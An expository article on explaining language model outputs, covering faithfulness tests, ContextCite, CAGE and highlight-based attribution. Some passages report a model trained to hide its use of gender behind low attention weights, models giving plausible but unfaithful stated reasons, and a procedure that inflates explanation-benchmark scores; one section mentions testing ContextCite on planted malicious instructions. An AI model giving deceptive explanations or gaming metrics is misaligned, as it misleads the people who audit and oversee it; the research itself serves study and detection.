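# Local, global and conversation-based explanations of language model outputs

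## What it means to explain a language model's output, and how explanations are tested

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given some words, it computes how likely each possible continuation is, and a chatbot writes its replies by repeating this prediction many times. Explaining an output means giving a person an account they can understand of why the network produced that output and not another. The field that develops these explanations is called explainability or interpretability, and many authors use the two terms interchangeably.

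### From text to the next token

Before the network processes text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model* (2025) describes as subwords. For example, "unexplained" might become "un", "explain" and "ed". All tokens come from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers.

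Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from other positions in the text, and the feed-forward part then works on each position separately. Both add their result to the list that is already there, so in the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) the list after layer ℓ is

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Δ(attention) + Δ(feed-forward).

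An activation is the list of numbers at one layer and position. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The software samples the next token from this distribution, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes, then appends it to the text and repeats the calculation.

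None of these steps produces a reason for the output. An old-fashioned program for judging loans might contain a line that rejects anyone with two missed payments, which a programmer could find and read. Nobody writes such lines for a language model. Training adjusts billions of numerical weights until the predictions improve, and whatever strategies emerge are spread across those weights. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a research summary from the company that makes the Claude models, says that these strategies "arrive inscrutable to us". A developer can record the entire calculation by printing every activation and still not know why the model gave a particular answer. The developer can also ask the model, but its reply comes from the same next-token process and so needs explaining too.

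### Local, global and conversation-based explanations

Suppose a lender gives a language model this file on an applicant: "Earns £31,000. Same employer for six years. Missed two card payments last year. Lives in Northfield." The model outputs "reject".

A local explanation is an account of why a model gave one particular output. For a rejected applicant, it might be "The sentence about missed payments contributed most to the rejection." It might also be a counterfactual, which describes how changing the input would have changed the output, such as "Without the missed payments, the output would have been 'approve'."

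A global explanation describes how a model, or a part of it, behaves across many inputs. For example, a global explanation of a whole model might be "The model rejects most applicants who missed a payment in the past year, whatever they earn." An explanation of a part might be "This neuron becomes active when a text mentions debt."

A conversation-based explanation comes in reply to questions. The applicant types "Why was I turned down?" and reads "Because of the two missed payments".

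Local and global describe the scope of an explanation, while conversation describes its form, so a conversation can give either. The reply about the missed payments is local. If the applicant then asks whether the model usually rejects people with missed payments, the answer is global. The same content can appear without a conversation. In *Explanations as Dialogues*, Mathur and Desai (2026) show a hospital-readmission risk score explained once as a bar chart and once as a chat. They argue that timing, tone and the chance to follow up help make an explanation work. Their claim concerns how people come to understand explanations, and a well-paced dialogue can still be wrong about the model.

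It matters a good deal whether the model describes itself in its own words or a separate system reports on it. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) presents a reporting system for a small neural network that scores applications for a higher credit-card limit. A language model reads the user's question and picks an explanation method from a fixed menu, though it may pick badly. Ordinary code then runs that method on the network and produces the numbers.

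The distinction between local and global explanations is older than chatbots. For large language models, its standard statement is in *Explainability for Large Language Models*, a survey by Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), which defines a local explanation as one for a specific input and a global explanation as an account of how the model works overall. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, by Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), reviews over 110 methods and treats scope (local or global) as one of six properties, which also include form and intended audience. It criticizes some classifications for listing "example-based", "local" and "global" as alternatives, since an explanation can be both example-based and local. More recent work divides explanations differently. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) adds a third level, mechanistic interpretability,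 which is the study of the computational structures inside a network. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), classifies explanations by form: highlighted pieces of the input, free-text reasons, and chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its final answer.

### Faithful, plausible, useful

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches the process that produced the output, plausible to the extent that people find it convincing, and useful if it helps someone do what they set out to do. An explanation can easily have one of these properties without the others.

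Suppose the word "Northfield" drove the rejection because the model's training text describes the place negatively. When the applicant asks, the model replies that the missed payments caused it. Any loan officer would find this explanation plausible, but it is unfaithful. It could still be useful, because an officer who reads it might go back to the file, confirm the missed payments and reach the decision that the bank's policy requires.

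The explanation "The word Northfield drove the rejection" is faithful, but a reader may well think the explanation method is at fault. Lyu and colleagues point out that an odd-looking explanation always leaves doubt about whether the model works in an odd way or the explanation is wrong. The Northfield explanation would be very useful to an auditor looking for discrimination, but of little use to an applicant who cannot move house. Lyu and colleagues also describe two extremes. A copy of all the model's weights is a perfectly faithful explanation that convinces nobody. Asking people how they would have decided, and presenting their answer as the model's reason, gives a perfectly plausible explanation that has nothing to do with the model.

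The reasons a model gives in words tend to be plausible. In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) attribute this to training. Models learn from human-written text, so they produce the sort of reason a human would write, and later training on human feedback rewards replies that look coherent to the person rating them. Neither step checks the stated reason against the model's computation. Mathur and Desai give the example of a traveller who asks an assistant why it suggested a destination. The assistant replies that he had mentioned a child and a liking for the outdoors. He did mention both, and the reply is helpful, but he cannot tell whether those remarks influenced the suggestion or the assistant put the explanation together afterwards.

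Explanations can also be made deliberately deceptive. Lyu and colleagues describe an experiment by Pruthi and colleagues (2020) on attention weights, the numbers that set how much the network draws on each word. People often display these weights as an explanation. The researchers trained a model to keep the weights on "he" and "she" very low while still using gender to make its predictions, so a user looking at the weights would have seen no sign of bias.

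People can draw false conclusions even from a faithful explanation. In interviews with nine people, Xuan and colleagues found that participants read local explanations correctly when these contained the information they wanted. When the information was missing, participants often filled the gap with guesses about how the explanation worked. A typical mistake is to see that a feature lowered an applicant's score and conclude that raising that feature would help. Giving people more charts, or a chatbot that fetched more explanations, did not reliably correct such mistakes. A different version did better in an online study with 316 participants. It told users what the explanation could not support, then supplied one that could.

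Researchers seldom test explanations with users. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness, and 11% included a study with users. These figures are based on what the papers claim, so they don't show how good the faithfulness tests were.

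### Four ways to test an explanation

Researchers test whether an explanation is faithful by predicting what should happen if it is, then checking whether that happens. They test it indirectly because nobody can look up the true reason for a model's output and compare the explanation with it. People cannot judge faithfulness just by reading the explanation either, because they would have to know the reason already, in which case they would not need the explanation.

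The most common check is ablation: delete what the explanation calls important and see whether the output changes. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that mark the evidence behind their answers, gave this check its usual formulas. Let x be the full input, r the part that the explanation picks out, and p(·) the probability the model gives to its original answer. Then

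comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone).

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the important part of the input should make the model's answer less probable. Its sufficiency should be close to zero, because the important part alone should give the answer about the same probability as the full input (the name is confusing, since a low number is the good result). Suppose the model gives "reject" a probability of 0.90 on the full loan file, 0.35 without the missed payments, and 0.80 with only the missed payments. Comprehensiveness is then 0.55 and sufficiency is 0.10, both respectable. A negative comprehensiveness would mean that the answer became more probable when the supposed reason was removed. For methods that give every word an attribution score, which measures how much the word contributed, DeYoung and colleagues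 delete the highest-scoring 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and average the results.

Ablation removes words from a text, leaving an input unlike anything the model was trained on. The output may change because the input is strange, regardless of which words are missing. DeYoung and colleagues therefore also scored words picked at random. On e-SNLI, a set of short sentence pairs where the model judges whether one follows from the other, deleting random words gave an average comprehensiveness of 0.081. Deleting words chosen by attention weights gave 0.105, only slightly more, while the best method they tried gave 0.437. A comprehensiveness score is therefore hard to interpret without the score for random deletion.

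If the model is retrained on ablated inputs, they are no longer unlike its training data, but the test is then on a different model. Ablated text can also be detected, which makes it possible to inflate scores on these tests. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) reports a procedure that uses a detector for such inputs and raised comprehensiveness from 0.03 to 0.73 on a set of yes/no questions, without changing the model's score on the task itself.

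A cleaner test uses inputs built so that the tester already knows what causes the model's output. Lyu and colleagues describe a version for film reviews. The researchers shuffle the labels at random, so that nothing in the reviews predicts them. Then they change every article to "the" in reviews now labelled positive and to "a" in the others. A model that beats chance on this data must be using the articles, and a faithful explanation has to point to them. For a chatbot, the tester can plant a hint in the prompt and see whether the stated reasons mention it. Failing such a test is strong evidence against an explanation method, but planted causes are simple, so a method that passes may still miss the many interacting influences behind an ordinary answer.

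Explanations should also help people predict the model's output. If missed payments explain the rejection, someone who has read the explanation should be able to forecast the output on a counterfactual file, such as one with a clean payment record or one with a different address. Researchers call this simulatability and usually measure it as the gain in accuracy over a forecaster who has not seen the explanation. The forecaster can be a person or another model. Of the four tests, this one is closest to what a user wants from an explanation, but the score also depends on how the forecaster makes predictions. An explanation can score well without describing any mechanism if its wording gives away the answer. People also find it hard to set aside their own view of the right answer, so they may predict what a sensible lender would do rather than what the model would do.

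The last approach leaves the input alone and changes the activations. In activation patching, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets it out, the researcher runs the model on one input that shows the behaviour and on another that does not, then copies an activation from the first run into the second. With m as some measure of the behaviour, such as the score for "reject" minus the score for "approve", the share of the behaviour that returns is

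(m patched − m without) / (m with − m without).

A value near 1 means that the copied activation is enough to restore the behaviour, at least on inputs like those tested. Anthropic describes a related intervention on Claude, which outputs "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When researchers replaced the internal representation of Texas with that of California, the output changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses the intermediate step of identifying the state.

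Interventions have a strangeness problem too, because they can put the network into a state that no real input would cause. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this geometrically. Suppose each activation is a pair of numbers, and all natural activations lie within a circle of radius r. Combining the first number from the circle's rightmost point with the second number from its topmost point gives an activation r√2 from the centre, outside the circle. Often this does no harm, because later layers ignore the difference. But the unnatural state can also activate a pathway that ordinary inputs never use, so that the network produces the expected answer through a mechanism it wouldn't normally use.

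*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested how readily interventions succeed through pathways a model does not normally use. Liu and Chen planted pathways in four language models that stayed silent on every ordinary test prompt, then ran about 1.4 million interventions. One popular method searches for the direction in activation space that carries a given piece of information. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", between 81% and 100% of that method's successes ran mostly through the planted pathways when those pathways pushed individual neurons outside their normal range. On the same task, a check based on the distance between the altered activation and its nearest natural neighbours did worse than chance at catching these false successes. The paper's own detector did well when single neurons behaved abnormally, but became unreliable when each neuron stayed within its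 usual range and only the combination was odd.

Planted pathways show what can go wrong but are weaker evidence of how often it does. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, a more recent model, the figure was about 30% for one restricted form of the search on a grammar task. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because the true mechanism in an unmodified model is unknown.

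## Tracing an answer to sentences in the prompt: ContextCite

Chatbots often answer from text in the prompt, such as a contract, a page of search results or a loan file. A reader may want to know which sentences of that text produced a particular claim. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) named this problem context attribution and proposed a method that researchers still used as a baseline in 2026. ContextCite deletes random sets of sentences from the prompt and uses the changes in the answer's probability to work out how much each sentence contributed. The result is a local explanation, in the form of a list of attribution scores for one answer.

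### Causing a statement and supporting it

A sentence in the prompt can cause a model to make a statement that the sentence doesn't support. Suppose a loan file reads "Missed no payments until last year" and the model misreads it, writing "The applicant has never missed a payment." Someone correcting the error needs to find the misread sentence. A search for the statement's causes should find it, whereas a search for supporting evidence would find nothing.

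A sentence can also support an answer without causing it. If the prompt mentions that Paris is the capital of France, that sentence supports the answer "Paris", but the model would probably have given the same answer without it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call scores contributive if they measure what caused the answer, and corroborative if they measure what supports it. ContextCite's scores are contributive. The citations that chatbots print beside their claims are usually meant to be corroborative, since developers train or prompt the model to point to text that backs up those claims.

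### Leave-one-out, Shapley values and LIME

The simplest contributive score is leave-one-out: delete one sentence and measure how much less probable the original answer becomes. With R for the response, Q for the question and C for the context, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, write it as

score of sentence i = log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without sentence i).

In the earlier loan example, deleting the missed payments cut the probability of "reject" from 0.90 to 0.35, which gives a score of log 0.90 − log 0.35, or about 0.94. Scoring every sentence in a 100-sentence context this way takes 101 runs of the model. AttriBoT can make this more than 300 times faster by reusing calculations for the text before the deleted sentence, testing whole paragraphs before testing individual sentences in the important ones, and using a small model in place of a large one from the same family.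 On one set of questions, scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from a 70-billion-parameter model, and even a 1-billion-parameter model reached 0.88.

Leave-one-out only measures what a sentence adds when all the others are present. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for games with several players, also covers the cases where some of the others are missing. The calculation starts with an empty context, adds the sentences one at a time, and records how much each addition changes the model's output. It repeats this for every possible order and averages the results for each sentence. Four sentences have 24 possible orders and ten have more than 3.6 million, so exact calculation soon becomes impractical. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) scores whole documents this way and finds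 it feasible only for small numbers of them.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, instead blanks random sets of input features, records a classifier's score each time, and fits a surrogate model, here a linear formula that predicts the score based on which features remain. Samples that resemble the original input count for more in the fit. The formula's coefficients are the explanation, and other researchers have used them to build rules that summarize whole models. In 2017 Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME estimates Shapley values when the samples are weighted in a particular way, and they called this version Kernel SHAP.

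ContextCite is roughly LIME for generated text, with every sample weighted equally. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tried Kernel SHAP's weighting. Deleting the sentences ranked highest by that method affected the answer less than deleting those ranked highest with equal weights, especially with few samples.

### The algorithm

ContextCite works as follows.

1. Split the context into d sentences.
2. Draw a random list v of d ones and zeros, so that each sentence has an even chance of staying (1) or going (0).
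3. Give the model the shortened context and the question, and calculate the probability f(v) of the original answer. The model does not write a new one.
4. Convert this probability to a logit, g(v) = log[f(v) / (1 − f(v))].
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new random lists.
6. Fit the formula b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d to the logits, choosing the weights that minimise the squared errors plus a penalty proportional to |w₁| + … + |w_d|.
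7. Report each weight as the attribution score of its sentence.

Step 4 uses logits because a linear formula can produce any number, and so can a logit, while a probability must lie between 0 and 1. The penalty in step 6, known as LASSO, sets many of the weights to exactly zero. This suits the task because an answer usually depends on few sentences, even in a long context. To explain one statement within a longer answer, step 3 uses the probability of that statement given the context, the question and everything the model wrote before it.

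In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences, and ContextCite needed 32 random deletions to explain the answer. An ordinary linear fit would have had 99 unknowns and far too few measurements to determine them. With the penalty, the number of deletions needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences.

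Two sentences were mainly responsible for the answer. The logits fell into four clusters, depending on which of the two were present. The effect of deleting both was about the sum of their separate effects, which is why a linear formula worked so well.

### How well the scores predict deletions

Cohen-Wang and colleagues judge attribution scores by two measures. The top-k log-probability drop is how much the answer's log-probability falls after deleting the k highest-scoring sentences. It is the comprehensiveness test from the previous section on a logarithmic scale. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) evaluates the scores of all the sentences. The tester deletes new random sets of sentences, adds up the scores of the sentences left each time, and calculates the rank correlation between these sums and the answer's actual probabilities. An LDS of 1 means that the sums rank the deletions in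 the same order as the actual probabilities.

They tested ContextCite with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: questions about Wikipedia articles, questions that require several documents, and news summaries. With 32 deletions, it matched or beat leave-one-out, text similarity, and scores from gradients and attention weights. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) later ran a similar comparison in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, using the same three datasets and Llama-3-8B. ContextCite's LDS was 0.97, 0.87 and 0.94, compared with 0.88, 0.76 and 0.85 for AttriBoT. The test favours ContextCite because the method fits its weights to random deletions and is then scored on more of them, but predicting the effect of deletions is its purpose, and it does this well.

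Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on articles in which they had planted malicious instructions, so that the cause of the model's response was known. ContextCite ranked these instructions as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. Some of the test sets were small, with 20 handwritten attacks in one and 22 automatically generated attacks in another.

In one of the failures, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about Tupper Lake, New York, and ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a war protester who had set himself on fire, not to the planted text. The model refused that topic even without the attack, so ContextCite may have found the real cause.

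Deleting a sentence can also change the meaning of those that remain. If a sentence about John is followed by one about Charlie and then one about where "he" likes to travel, deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John. The score for the sentence about Charlie then includes the effect of a false statement about John.

### When two sentences state the same fact

Suppose a loan file mentions the missed payments twice, once in the clerk's notes and once in the credit report. The model gives "reject" a probability of 0.9 if at least one of these sentences is present and 0.1 if neither is. Leave-one-out gives both sentences a score of zero, because deleting either one leaves the probability at 0.9. Someone reading those scores would conclude that the missed payments were irrelevant, even though mentioning them raises the probability of rejection from 0.1 to 0.9. AttriBoT approximates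 leave-one-out, so it has the same problem.

ContextCite does better here. On the logit scale, 0.9 is about 2.2 and 0.1 is about −2.2. When the clerk's sentence is present, the logit is always 2.2. When it is absent, the logit is 2.2 half the time and −2.2 the other half, for an average of 0. An unpenalised linear fit therefore gives both the clerk's sentence and the credit report a weight of 2.2. Their Shapley values on this scale are also 2.2, because each sentence adds 4.4 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second.

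The scores now show that both sentences matter, but the linear formula still gets the probabilities wrong:

| Sentences left in | Actual probability of "reject" | Probability from the linear fit |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| One | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.25 |

A linear formula cannot represent "either one is enough". It predicts that deleting one copy will do some damage, which is false, and underestimates the damage from deleting both. Additional copies lower each score further. A single statement of the fact would score 4.4, but each of four copies would score only about 0.55, because a copy makes a difference only when the random deletion has removed the other three. A decisive fact that the file repeats several times can therefore rank below a minor detail that it mentions once. The Shapley value of each of the four copies would be 1.1.

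Cohen-Wang and colleagues name repeated information as a likely cause of failure and suggest testing the fit on deletions that were not used to produce it. The LDS can miss a poor fit because it measures only rank order. For the two-sentence example, the LDS is fairly high, at about 0.82, but comparing the predicted probabilities with the actual ones would reveal the poor fit.

Real documents repeat facts often enough for this to matter. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied questions about long PDFs from a benchmark that marks the passage containing each answer. In 19.5% of their main test sample, the document also stated a required fact elsewhere. Among questions about financial reports, the share was 14 out of 26, counting an earlier sample as well. When they ran ContextCite on documents with such copies, the marked passage received about a third of the score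 that a passage without copies received. All the copies together received about as much as a single passage would have, so the method had divided the credit among them.

They also hid passages from four models. Between 41% and 56% of the correct answers stayed correct when the marked passage was hidden but became wrong when every known copy was hidden. Each model contributed only 25 to 32 answers, though the effect was large in all four. Hiding one passage shows whether the answer depends on that passage, while testing whether it depends on the fact requires hiding every copy. Yuan and colleagues point out that no combination of deletions can show which copy the model read.

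### When the model already knows the fact

A model's weights can also contain a fact stated in the prompt, and editing the prompt doesn't remove it from the weights. If the model would give "reject" a probability of 0.9 with or without the relevant sentences, every deletion-based score for those sentences is zero.

Trinh and colleagues created this situation deliberately. They took three models and fine-tuned them, meaning that they trained them further, on a collection of cybersecurity texts. Without any context, Llama 3 8B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose from 42.2% to 76.6%, so it had clearly learned something. For each question they then assembled a context of six segments, three from the texts used in training and three from texts that the fine-tuning had left out. They applied ContextCite, AttriBoT and two other methods, TokenShapley and TracLLM, and introduced four metrics:

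- The base-model context attribution score asks whether the top-ranked segments help the original model answer correctly. It combines the share of the context's benefit that these segments provide alone with the share that disappears when they are removed, as the square root of the product.
- Cross-model context attribution consistency compares a method's rankings of the segments before and after fine-tuning, with most of the emphasis on the top places. Identical rankings score 1.
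- The attribution preservation score is the harmonic mean of those two numbers, so a method needs both to do well.
- Source separation precision is the share of segments that a method correctly labels as new to the model or already in its weights. Guessing scores 0.5.

On Llama 3 8B, all four methods had very low consistency, between 0.36 and 0.43, when shuffling six segments at random would score about 0.33. The larger Qwen 3 32B scored somewhat higher, at 0.37 to 0.56. No method could distinguish new information from old, and the best source separation precision was 0.52. The methods were not designed for this task, so Trinh and colleagues had to add a rule to convert the methods' scores into labels.

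A score for the effect of deleting a segment should fall once the model has learned the segment's content, because the model then needs the segment less. The scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM did shift downwards after fine-tuning. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the methods give unfaithful attributions when the model already has the knowledge, but this is too strong as a general conclusion. It requires a segment that supports the right answer to keep its score even after the model has learned its content. A near-zero score may correctly show that the text did not change the output, yet be useless for judging whether the text supports it.

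The change in the rankings is harder to interpret. Some change is expected, because the models had been trained on the sources of three of the six segments. Agreement so close to chance might also mean that the rankings were unstable from the start. Comparing repeated runs on an unchanged model would help settle this, but the study does not report such a comparison.

A near-zero score can mean that a sentence is irrelevant, that the prompt repeats it elsewhere, or that the model had already learned the fact in training. The model may still have used the sentence, even if it could have answered without it. Trinh and colleagues give the example of documentation stating that a certain command works in version 1 of a programming library. If the model learned this in training, the passage may score close to zero, and a system that discards low-scoring text would remove the evidence a programmer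 needs to check the answer.

### When the answer depends on the model's own reasoning

Suppose the context mentions that a man was born in 1990, and the model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." ContextCite should trace the first sentence to the context, but it may find no source for the second. It calculates the probability of "He is 34 years old" with the model's first sentence still in place, so deleting the birth year from the context makes little difference. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which becomes more serious when a model writes a long chain of thought before it answers.

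Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, address this problem with a method called CAGE. CAGE first applies an existing attribution method to each sentence the model wrote, scoring how much the prompt and the model's earlier sentences influenced it. It sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest so that the influences on each sentence add up to 1. Then it multiplies the influences along each path from the prompt to the answer and adds up the products.

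In the age example, suppose that "born in 1990" takes 0.9 of its influence from the prompt's sentence about the birth and 0.1 from a sentence giving today's date. The sentence about his age takes 0.8 from the model's own "born in 1990", 0.05 directly from the birth sentence and 0.15 directly from the date. Looking only at direct influence, the date seems three times as important as the birth. CAGE gives the birth sentence 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.77 and the date 0.15 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.23. For longer chains, with all the direct influences in a matrix A, the total influence is

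A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix, A covers direct influence, A² covers paths through one intermediate sentence, and so on.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models by deleting prompt sentences in order of their scores and measuring how much the probability of the output fell. Across three datasets, adding CAGE improved the attribution methods in all 80 comparisons in the main results. The average improvement was 16% on maths problems and 11% on the other two datasets. They did not compare CAGE with ContextCite or other surrogate models.

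Unlike ContextCite, CAGE always gives the prompt full credit for the answer, even if the model answered from memory, because the influences must add up to 1. CAGE also removes negative scores, which hides any sentence that made the answer less likely. Walker and Ewetz present the graph as a simplified picture of how influence spreads and do not claim that it describes the model's internal computation.

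The same difficulty arises when a chatbot works through many turns and calls other software. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) describes an airline assistant that promises a customer a full refund from travel insurance. Ordinary attribution points to the message confirming the cancellation, which does not mention insurance. Tokengeist traces the promise to the assistant's earlier decision that the customer was eligible, and from there to the health reason the customer had given. Across four models, this step-by-step tracing raised the share of original sources found from 11–38% to 82–94%.

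ContextCite can do the scoring at each step, and it recovered the links between turns almost as well as averaged attention weights. But a single pass over one claim in the shorter conversations took 9.5 seconds with ContextCite and about 0.2 seconds with attention weights. Tang and colleagues used language models to produce the reference answers for these tests, and people checked a sample. The tests therefore measure how well a method finds where information came from in the transcript, which is not quite the same as finding what caused the model to write the claim.

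## Highlighted words checked against known sources

ContextCite scores whole sentences, but many explanation tools score each token and highlight the highest-scoring ones. Someone who sees "Ankara" highlighted in a passage will assume that the model took its answer from that passage. Checking this requires prompts where the model's source is known from other evidence. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) builds a benchmark from such prompts.

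### Passages that contradict the model's memory

Sun and colleagues first ask a model a question without any passage, to see what it learned in training. They then ask it again with a passage that states a different answer. For example, a model answers from memory that the football club Newport County has its headquarters in Newport, and is then given a passage that falsely places them in Ankara, Turkey. The model used the passage if it now answers "Ankara", and relied on memory if it still answers "Newport".

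The benchmark has four set-ups of this kind:

| Set-up | What the prompt contains | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting | A passage placing the club's headquarters in Ankara | Newport (memory), Ankara |
| Irrelevant | A passage placing a wrestling company's headquarters in Santiago | Newport (memory), Santiago |
| Double-conflicting | The Ankara passage, then one that says the club is based in Calgary | Ankara, Calgary |
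| Mixed | The Santiago passage, then the Ankara passage | Santiago, Ankara |

Sun and colleagues also ran the last two with the passages in reverse order. They took their questions from four existing datasets. Two of these have short passages, and the other two, Fakepedia and ConflictQA, have passages roughly ten or more times as long.

The model's answer shows which passage it used, but not which words in the passage mattered. The benchmark treats the answer word, here "Ankara", as the right one to highlight. The football example is also ambiguous, because the false passage describes the club as "based in Newport, Wales", which supports the remembered answer too.

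### Four ways to highlight words

Token ablation applies leave-one-out to tokens, replacing each one in turn with a meaningless filler token. It needs one model run per token in the prompt.

Integrated gradients needs far fewer runs. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when an input changes very slightly, which can be misleading. Suppose an output climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only reason the output is 1. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solved this by adding up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline x′ to the actual input x:

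IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the model's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In a language model, the inputs are the numbers in each token's embedding, which represents the token when it enters the network. A token's score is the sum of the scores for those numbers. Sun and colleagues used a row of filler tokens as the baseline.

The scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues chose their method for mathematical properties like this one because they found experimental tests inconclusive.

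Completeness fixes the total attribution, but how the method divides it among the inputs depends on the baseline. For example, f = x₁ × x₂ outputs 1 at the input (1, 1).

- With the baseline (0, 0), both inputs rise together, so the point on the line is (α, α). The gradient for x₁ is x₂, which equals α, and the integral of α from 0 to 1 is ½. The same holds for x₂, so each input gets a score of ½.
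- With the baseline (1, 0), x₁ does not change, so x₁ − x₁′ is zero and x₁ gets nothing. The gradient for x₂ is x₁, which is 1 all along the line, so x₂ gets a score of 1.

Both sets of scores add up to 1, and each is correct for its own comparison. The first compares the input with one where both factors are missing, and the second compares it with one where x₁ is present. A user who sees only the highlighted words cannot tell which comparison produced them.

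Even with a fixed baseline, how credit is divided among the inputs is partly a convention. For f = min(x₁, x₂), with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while the Shapley values are ½ each. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these results "somewhat subjective". They also argued that integrated gradients was the only method of its type with certain desirable properties. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers later found counterexamples to this claim, and proves four new uniqueness results.

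The third method displays attention weights. Each layer has several attention heads, each with its own weights for how much to draw on every earlier token. Sun and colleagues pick the last-layer head that contributes most to the answer and highlight the tokens it weights most heavily.

In 2019, researchers disagreed about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace found that the weights correlated poorly with other measures of importance, and that very different weights could produce almost the same prediction. They concluded that attention is not explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that this experiment had separated the weights from the parameters that compute them, so the trained model would not produce the alternative weights. They argued that attention can be a valid explanation in some cases and proposed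 ways to test when. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes a third study, in which Serrano and Smith removed tokens until the model's decision changed. They found that multiplying the attention weights by their gradients identified the important tokens better than using the weights alone.

Sun and colleagues' MechLight also displays one head's attention weights but chooses the head differently. Each head adds a list of numbers to a running total, which the network finally converts into token scores. Converting one head's contribution separately shows how much it directly raises the scores for "Ankara" and "Newport". When the model has answered "Ankara", MechLight searches every layer for the head that most favours "Ankara" over "Newport" and highlights the tokens that head attends to. This calculation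 does not account for any later layer that cancels the head's contribution. It also requires the rival answer in advance, which the benchmark supplies but an ordinary user may not have.

### Which source did the model use?

Sun and colleagues tested whether someone could tell from the highlights where the answer came from. They took the five highest scores in the passage and calculated how much these reduced the uncertainty about the source:

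share of uncertainty removed = I(Y; X) / H(Y).

Y is the source the model used, X is the five scores, H(Y) is the uncertainty about the source before seeing the scores, and I(Y; X) is how much the scores reduce that uncertainty. A perfect explanation would remove 100% of the uncertainty.

With one conflicting passage, token ablation removed a median of about 19.8% of the uncertainty across combinations of model and dataset. MechLight removed about 16.5%, and integrated gradients and attention weights each removed about 9%. All four methods did better when the passage was irrelevant. With two passages, MechLight removed 24.9% of the uncertainty about which one the model had used, and ablation removed 17.9%.

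When the two passages were long, the methods also had opposite position biases. Ablation and integrated gradients tended to give higher scores to the later passage, which was closer to the question, while attention weights and MechLight gave higher scores to the earlier one. The biases remained when the researchers swapped the passages, so content did not cause them. Language models treat early and late text differently, and Sun and colleagues leave open how much of the bias comes from the models. But all four methods explained the same models, so the opposite biases cannot both be accurate. When one of these methods highlights words at one end of a long prompt, the highlighting may simply reflect the method's position bias.

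Another measure was how high each method ranked the answer word. A method scores 1 if the word comes first, ½ if second, ⅓ if third and so on, and these scores are averaged over many examples. With one conflicting passage, MechLight had a median of 0.345, integrated gradients 0.310 and ablation 0.175, while attention weights averaged 0.147. Accuracy fell as passages got longer. On ConflictQA, no method reliably placed the answer word among the top ten tokens.

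Sun and colleagues conclude that integrated gradients and attention weights have no value for showing how a model uses its context. This is too harsh on integrated gradients, which came second at locating the answer word. The method could find the word "Ankara" in the passage but gave little indication of whether the model had used that passage or its memory. Sun and colleagues also calculated gradients at only ten points along the line, whereas Sundararajan and colleagues suggest 20 to 300, so using more points might have improved the results somewhat.

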